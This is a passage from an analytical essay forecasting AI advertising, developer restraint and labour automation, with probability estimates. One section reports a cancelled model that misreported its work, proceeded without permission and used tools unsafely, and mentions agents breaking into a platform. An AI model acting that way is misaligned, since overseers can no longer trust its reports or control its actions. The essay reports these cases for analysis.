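Meta's use of AI conversations differs by region. Since 16 December 2025, it has used what people discuss with Meta AI to choose the posts and advertisements they see on its other services. Somebody who chats about hiking might see advertisements for boots on Instagram. Meta said it would not use conversations about subjects such as religion, health or political views for this purpose, but users can opt out of the rest only by not using the assistant. The policy did not apply in the European Union, Britain or South Korea, which all have strict privacy laws.

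The difference is most likely due to the law, as it is with prescription drug advertising, so these places are regulated exceptions. They would stop being exceptions if regulators accepted a version of the policy, such as one that asked users for consent.

The same laws have not kept advertising out of assistants altogether. In August OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) announced advertisements in 31 European countries, including Germany and France. OpenAI can choose an advertisement based on the current conversation, much as DuckDuckGo does based on a search. Whether it also uses a person's other activity in ChatGPT depends on the country and the user's settings. A forecaster would have been right to expect European law to limit the use of personal data without blocking advertising in assistants.

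Other countries may lack ads for reasons unrelated to the law, because companies often launch in stages. OpenAI left out Israel when it extended its advertising system to the Middle East at the end of August, according to CTech's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT ads hit $1 billion*. Google's October list for AI Mode includes no member of the European Union.

### A forecast about the majority

The forecast is that on 31 December 2027, at least four of the seven assistants in the table will show paid advertisements inside conversations to adults who use them for free in the United States. The evidence will be the companies' help pages or announcements or, if those don't cover the question, reports with screenshots from two established news organisations. A test of advertisements counts if the company has confirmed it and ordinary users can see it. Advertisements in AI Mode don't count as advertisements in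 the Gemini app. If a company renames an assistant, its successor takes its place. An assistant that has been closed counts as having no advertisements.

ChatGPT and Copilot are very likely to keep their advertisements, and Claude and Perplexity are unlikely to start. The forecast therefore comes true if at least two of the other three carry them. Reasonable estimates are

- 0.8 for the Gemini app, because Google is hiring for the work and has already tried out formats in AI Mode,
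- 0.7 for Meta AI, because nearly all of Meta's revenue comes from advertising, though it already profits from the conversations without putting advertisements in them, and
- 0.6 for Grok, because Musk announced the plan long ago but often changes course.

If the three decisions are independent, the chance that at least two of the assistants carry advertisements is 0.79. The decisions probably aren't independent, because a public backlash or a weak advertising market would affect all three. If they depended entirely on one common cause, so that Grok never had advertisements unless Meta AI did, and Meta AI never had them unless Gemini did, the chance would be 0.70. A forecast of 0.75 lies between the two.

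A useful early indicator is whether Google has announced a launch date for advertisements in the Gemini app by 30 June 2027. Suppose the chance of an announcement by then is 70 percent if the forecast will come true and 30 percent if it will fail. The forecast then rises to 0.88 if Google announces a date by the deadline and drops to 0.56 if it doesn't. Google's privacy notice for Gemini (2026) is also worth watching. It already covers information from connected apps and from Search and YouTube history, so Google doesn't lack data. Earlier versions said that Google was not using Gemini conversations to show advertisements and would tell users if that changed.

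### A forecast about the holdout

The other forecast is that by 31 December 2027, Anthropic will have shown paid advertisements in Claude to members of the public in any country. Test advertisements count, as does sponsored content that users have chosen to see. Announcing advertisements without showing any doesn't count, nor does charging a shop a fee when Claude completes a purchase. Resolution relies on Anthropic's statements, with the same fallback as before.

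A few cases give a rough initial estimate of how often companies reverse pledges like Anthropic's, though no proper comparison set exists. Netflix told shareholders in July 2019 that it was not moving into advertising, then introduced a cheaper plan with advertisements in November 2022. WhatsApp's founders explained in 2012 why they sold no advertisements, and a later owner announced them in 2025. Signal and Proton have each gone about twelve years without advertisements. That is two reversals in about 40 company-years, or 5 percent a year.

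These cases come from memory, so the true rate could be several times higher or lower. Anthropic also differs from all four. It has outside shareholders to satisfy, as Netflix did, which makes a reversal more likely than at Signal or Proton. But it depends much less on consumers than Netflix did, and it would need months to build an advertising system and explain the change. A forecast of 0.06 over about thirteen months seems reasonable.

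The universal claim also requires Perplexity to return to advertising and all the others to have ads, so it has about a 1 percent chance of being true at the end of 2027.

The best early indicator would be a job listing like Google's. Anthropic buys advertising for its own products, so a listing would count only if the job involved selling advertising space in Claude or building a system to display advertisements there. Suppose such a listing has a 50 percent chance of appearing by 30 June 2027 if Anthropic is going to reverse its decision by the deadline, and a 2 percent chance if it isn't. Finding one would raise the forecast from 0.06 to about 0.61, while finding none would lower it only to 0.03.

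### What would show that the holdout is temporary

Advertisements in Claude would settle the matter, but there should be earlier signs, such as a narrower pledge from Anthropic. The current pledge rules out both sponsored links next to a conversation and advertiser influence on the answers. If Anthropic began to promise only the second, its position would be close to OpenAI's. Anthropic also concedes in the pledge that advertising which users choose to see might avoid some of the problems, so an optional plan with sponsored content is the easiest way for it to introduce ads.

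Changes in Anthropic's business could matter more than the wording of its pledge. If its free audience grew much faster than its sales to companies, it would have the common cause it now lacks. Higher advertising revenue per user at OpenAI would also increase the revenue Anthropic gives up by refusing advertisements. Netflix changed its position on advertising in April 2022, when it reported its first loss of subscribers in more than ten years. A similar setback at Anthropic would be the real test of its pledge. If Claude stayed free of advertisements through a year of weak sales to companies, while OpenAI was earning $10 or more from each free user, it would be much harder to argue that Anthropic was only waiting until advertising paid.

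## Two unsettled claims: no developer can hold back, and all work will be automated

The claim about advertising was easy to check because anyone can open an assistant and look for ads. Two larger claims are harder to test, and neither is settled. One is that competition prevents any leading AI developer from holding back. The other is that machines will end up doing all paid work.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement by AI company staff on slowing AI development that now has 1,386 signatories, refers to "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". That pressure could support either of two versions of the claim that no developer can hold back. One is that no leading developer will give up a gain its rivals are pursuing. The other is that dangerous systems will arrive at about the same time whatever one developer does. A single leading developer holding back refutes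 the first version, but the second could still be true after many such cases.

### What three developers held back

OpenAI planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but cancelled the release on 28 September. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model wrote better than earlier models and was better at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, continued without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe.

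OpenAI had a more capable product nearly ready to sell, so it gave up something, but it is harder to say how much. Businesses don't want an agent that misreports its work, and OpenAI was already under scrutiny because its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. Beaumont (2026) notes that AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day (*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The loss was also brief, because OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

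OpenAI also interrupted work at an earlier stage, pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* had cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that an upcoming model might reach a level of hacking ability that the company classes as critical. OpenAI says the pause hurt it competitively, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

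Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted better security and alignment first, and that no incident prompted the decision. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, a six-week delay would use up nearly half of its lead.

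The Chinese developer Moonshot gave up some capability instead of time. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model anyone can download, it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws. A version trained with the material solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, the released version solved 81 percent, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's predecessor had solved 33.3 percent. Moonshot therefore gave up about a sixth of the improvement (9.5 of 57.2 points).

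These cases refute the claim that no leading developer ever holds back. But the known losses were only weeks of time or a few points on a test, so the cases are poor evidence of what a developer would do if holding back meant permanently losing its position.

### How little one delay changes

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model to estimate the effect of Anthropic's six-week delay to one training run. It estimates that the delay puts back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or 5 to 7 percent of the six weeks (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Anthropic didn't stop its other research. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

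Anthropic's other new limit may matter more. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to make later models more capable. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The table gives the estimated delay if developers followed such a rule throughout the period when AI is automating its own development. The last column comes from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), which used the same group's model.

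| Waiting period | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

The delays are short because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock point out that Amodei hoped pacing would gain "an extra year or two", and 126 days is about a third of a year. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, is harsher. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares the plan to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

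All these figures come from one model of a process nobody has observed, and Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is wide. The value of a delay also depends on how much time is left. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months. If that is right, four extra months would add a lot of time, though 2 or 3 days would still be negligible.

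Moonshot's decision also lowered its own score on the hacking test more than it lowered the best score among open models. Moonshot's score fell by 9.5 points. By Moonshot's count, a rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7 percent. If those two are the best open models at this task, the top score among models anyone can download fell by only 4.8 points, from 90.5 percent to 85.7, and it will rise again as soon as another developer publishes a stronger model.

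### Whether rivals follow

One company's restraint can have a larger effect if others copy it. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top" and gives hiring as an example. He writes that many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Competition could plausibly reward caution this way, but Amodei is describing it from memory and has an interest in the conclusion.

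Rivals have shown some signs of moving toward restraint. *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that in September the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei's call to slow down, while Nvidia's chief executive dissented. OpenAI has since proposed that developers prove their safeguards work before passing agreed thresholds, but it did not specify the thresholds. Public agreement requires little of a company, so a rival adopting a limit that hurt its own business would be better evidence.

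Governments can also restrict several companies at once. Parekh recounts that in June the American government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted access to OpenAI's. Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that the government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approved access customer by customer. Both companies were competing just as hard as before, but their customers still had to wait. These measures covered release, though, and a developer can still use an unreleased model for its own research.

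### Few companies, two countries

The blogger Fernando Borretti thinks AI development is too centralized to be inevitable and would be unusually easy to stop. In *On Inevitability* (2026), he argues that only two companies are really at the frontier, both in the same city, and that each small advance costs hundreds of billions of dollars. He adds that the few people able to make these advances move between the same employers, and that only the United States and China are in the race. He contrasts this with nuclear weapons, which Indonesia, Sweden and Switzerland all once wanted and even North Korea managed to build.

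Borretti also answers the argument that superintelligence is too valuable to refuse. He expects people to lose control of it and so get none of the benefit. He also points out that rich countries have given up valuable technologies, such as nuclear power, out of excessive caution. An earlier section showed that law has held back some technologies for decades, though often when substitutes existed.

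Concentration makes control easier because a government has fewer companies to inspect, but Borretti overstates how far the leaders are ahead. Constantin gives Moonshot's figures for Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4 percent, Kimi K3.1 Pro 65.7 percent and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 58.2 percent. If the United States had stopped its two leading companies in October, people could still have downloaded a Chinese model that was nearly as good at this kind of work. Stopping those companies might also slow Chinese developers, who may learn a lot from American releases, but it wouldn't stop them.

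The usual reply to Borretti is that China would carry on. Amodei considers a pause infeasible as well as undesirable, and insists that authoritarian states must not build AI first. He says the American lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Lifland thinks that making superintelligence safe will take many years, so even a complete American halt would use up the lead long before the work was done. Yet unlike Amodei, he wants a pause as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious, followed by negotiations. If the talks failed, American developers would resume, but only as fast as they had to.

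Borretti answers that Chinese leaders can understand the danger as well as anyone and don't want to destroy themselves. If so, mutual restraint would be possible, as in the second race game, provided each side could check on the other. So far there is little evidence either way. Amodei credits the White House with setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which could build trust but doesn't limit anyone's training.

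### A forecast about restraint

The claim about results is well supported for one company acting alone for a few weeks. Its weakest assumption is that a company that holds back will always be alone. Companies already copy one another's products, and governments have already restricted releases. Neither fact fits a model in which rivals ignore one another.

The most informative indicator is therefore whether a second leading developer adopts a costly limit that outsiders can verify. One forecast, using Amodei's proposed waiting period, is that by 31 December 2027, at least two of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI will each have kept a new model, its most capable so far, out of research on improving later models for at least 60 days after finishing its training. A wait required by law counts, but one caused by a technical fault doesn't. An outside evaluator or a government agency must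 confirm each company's statement that it waited.

A probability of 0.10 seems reasonable. Anthropic has adopted only 14 days, and a law would have to pass and take effect within about a year. Another serious incident could speed things up.

Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that another of the four developers adopts a waiting period of at least 14 days by 30 June 2027 if the forecast will come true, and a 20 percent chance if it will fail. Adoption would then raise the forecast to 0.31, and no adoption by that date would lower it to 0.03. A failed forecast would mean that the developers did not wait, which is weaker than the claim that they could not.

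### From a clean room to every job

The claim about work needs a different test, because it depends more on what happens when companies can automate than on whether they want to. Barnett and colleagues base much of their case on the example of cleaning, where a thousand robots can operate without the worker that even the best vacuum needs.

The example shows that robots could supply an almost unlimited amount of cleaning, but not that they would do it more cheaply than people. To use invented numbers, a cleaner who costs $20 an hour and cleans two rooms an hour costs $10 a room. Better equipment doubles the cleaner's speed and cuts the cost to $5 a room, ignoring the price of the equipment. A $60,000 robot that cleans 15,000 rooms before it wears out costs $4 a room, plus $2 for power, repairs and supervision. At $6 a room, the robot is cheaper than the cleaner with the old equipment but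 more expensive than the cleaner with better equipment. If the robot's price fell by half, it would cost $4 a room and be cheaper than either.

Barnett and colleagues accept that AI will assist workers in the short run, but they would answer that machines get cheaper over time while people don't. They are probably right about cleaning. However, their answer depends on a forecast of prices, and they don't give one in their essay.

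Even a cheap robot might leave some work for people. If robots do 95 percent of the work of cleaning a room and a person does the other 5 percent, each cleaner can look after twenty times as many rooms. Most cleaners would lose their jobs unless demand for cleaning grew enormously, but some people would still work as cleaners.

The prediction that all work will be automated combines three outcomes: machines can do the work, employers use them, and nobody pays people to do anything else. Whether employers use a machine depends on its price, the law and customers, as well as on what it can do. Evidence of adoption in one occupation doesn't settle what happens to work in general. When machines took over most farm work, for example, the farm workers' descendants found other jobs.

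### Work that people want from people

Some services are worth more because a person provides them. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) calls these "human-intrinsic" goods, and its main example is live music. Some of the audience would still want to hear a human, even if a robot could play every note perfectly.

Even a mild preference of this kind could have a large effect. The essay supposes that satisfaction depends on machine-made goods K and human labour L as follows:

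u = 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L).

Machines can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and people only 1. But each extra machine-made good adds less than the one before, and its price falls accordingly. When prices match the satisfaction that the last unit of each good adds, labour's share of spending is

Le^−L / (10Ke^−K + Le^−L).

If the number of people is fixed, L stays at 1 and labour's share rises from 9 percent when K is 1 to 52 percent when K is 5 and 99 percent when K is 10. Machines become so plentiful that their products cost almost nothing, and people spend nearly all their money on each other's company and performances.

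Despite this result, Forethought concludes that human-intrinsic goods probably won't keep labour's share of income high. Other things, such as natural beaches and historical artefacts, will stay scarce too. In contests like wars and lawsuits, each side may keep buying more machines because the other side does. Some wants, such as the wish for a longer life, may also have no limit.

The best objection is that listening to a human musician takes time. If a machine can provide an evening twice as enjoyable, many people would not attend the concert even if it were free. Current spending also gives reason for doubt, since arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1 percent of the American economy, and wages in that sector make up less than 0.6 percent.

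Pay can rise even if labour's share of income falls. If the economy grew a hundredfold while labour's share dropped from 60 to 5 percent, total pay would still rise about eightfold (100 × 5 ÷ 60). Forethought thinks wages could well rise even after machines can do everything, because people would still be relatively better at some tasks than at others, but it also allows that wages could fall to zero. We therefore can't infer how many people will have jobs from a forecast of labour's share alone.

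MIT FutureTech's *What will be scarce?* (2026) gives a current example of demand for human service. Coffee is easy to make by machine, and Starbucks automated more of its work to improve thin profit margins. It later decided this was a mistake and is now rolling back automation and hiring more baristas per shop. Its chief executive said that comfortable seats, ceramic cups and handwritten notes on cups led more customers to stay.

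Starbucks had the technology and a reason to cut its wage bill, so the case counts against the idea that companies automate whatever they can. The case is weaker evidence about the distant future. Starbucks changed the seats and cups as well as the staffing, so nobody can tell how much of the effect came from the baristas. Its customers also weren't choosing between a $6 coffee from a person and a $1 coffee from a capable robot. Given that choice, many might take the robot's, though a smaller chain could still do well with human staff.

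### How fast employers can change

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that automation will be slow even if AI improves quickly. They distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and people and organisations learning to use those products. The last stage takes longest. Factories needed roughly forty years to gain much from electric motors because the gain came from rebuilding the whole factory around the motors rather than just replacing the steam engine.

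They expect the same of AI, especially in medicine and other fields where mistakes are dangerous and regulators require evidence. They also expect jobs to shift towards telling AI systems what to do and checking the results. People would then still have paid work even after machines did most of the original tasks.

Electricity may be a poor guide to how quickly companies will adopt AI agents. A company can start using an agent over the internet without laying a cable, and agents may help with the reorganisation. New companies also weaken the argument. An insurer that starts with agents and ten employees has no old departments to rebuild, and if its costs are low enough, it can take customers from established insurers before they adapt. As with any other kind of selection, how quickly that happens depends on how much money the older companies lose.

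The argument that adoption will be slow is mostly about timing. It is compatible with the prediction that machines will do nearly all work in a century, but not with a prediction that they will do so in ten years. Because checking an agent's work is still a job, the idea that people will keep supervising machines challenges Barnett and colleagues more directly.

### What the forecasts ask

Forecasts about AI and work give very different dates, partly because they ask about different events.

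| Forecast | What it asks | Answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, published June 2026 | When AI on sale will beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, if this happens before 2100 | Median of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters | Physical work, and whether employers buy it |
| Grace and colleagues, surveyed in 2023 | When machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 50 percent chance by 2116 | Whether anyone uses them |
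| Erdil, 2025 | When AI will fully automate remote work | Median of about 2045 | Work done in person |
| Dwarkesh Patel, reported by Mowshowitz in November 2026 | When superintelligence will arrive | By 2030 | Adoption and employment |

Under the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, the system can cost up to five times as much as human labour. An employer would be unlikely to replace a clerk who costs $50,000 a year with a system that costs $250,000, so the forecast could come true without anyone losing a job.

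Patel's date is much earlier, and Mowshowitz says many people moved their forecasts to earlier dates in November 2026, after the panel had answered. But a date for superintelligence is a forecast of technical ability, and none of the four forecasts gives a probability that paid work will disappear.

A forecaster has to add the missing steps between ability and that outcome. As calculated earlier, the panel's answers imply about a 40 percent chance that the system they were asked about exists by 2050. Suppose there is then a 60 percent chance that agents do most non-physical work within ten years and, if they do, a 30 percent chance that people's paid hours in those occupations fall below a twentieth of today's level in the same period. The chance of all three is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.3, or about 7 percent. The 60 and 30 percent figures are guesses. Someone who shares Patel's view of timing would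 raise the 40 percent figure, but even raising it to 90 percent gives a result of only 16 percent.

### A forecast about office work

The weakest step in the Mechanize argument is the claim that the logic of the cleaning robot "applies to virtually every job". A room is just as clean whether a person or a robot cleaned it, but a concert isn't the same without human performers, and a school lesson or a nurse's visit may not be the same without a person either. A separate argument is needed for any job in which customers value having a person do the work or the law requires it.

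We can test this step by watching what happens to paid hours in a job after agents can do all its tasks for less than a worker costs. Higher scores on tests of AI ability would be much weaker evidence. A collapse in hours within a few years in most such jobs would strongly support Barnett and colleagues' view, while little change would mean that something other than a lack of AI ability is keeping people employed.

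Office and administrative support is a good place to start, because much of the work already happens on a computer. The forecast is that people in these occupations in the United States will work at least 30 percent fewer paid hours in 2030 than in 2025, while real output per person is higher than in 2025. The test for hours uses annual averages from the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey. If hours in 2026 are close to those in 2025, they will have to fall by about 8.5 percent a year over the next four years for the forecast to hold.

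That would be extremely fast for such a large group of workers, but agents are improving quickly and these jobs were already in slow decline. A probability of 0.20 allows for both. The 2028 averages will allow an early check. Suppose they have an 80 percent chance of showing a fall of at least 15 percent if the forecast will come true, and a 10 percent chance if it will fail. Seeing that fall would raise the forecast's probability to 0.67, and not seeing it would lower the probability to 0.05.

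The forecast covers only one group of occupations, so cleaning, nursing and music need separate forecasts. If it comes true, it will support Barnett and colleagues' view of office work, but up to 70 percent of the hours could remain, and some of the people who left may be working elsewhere.
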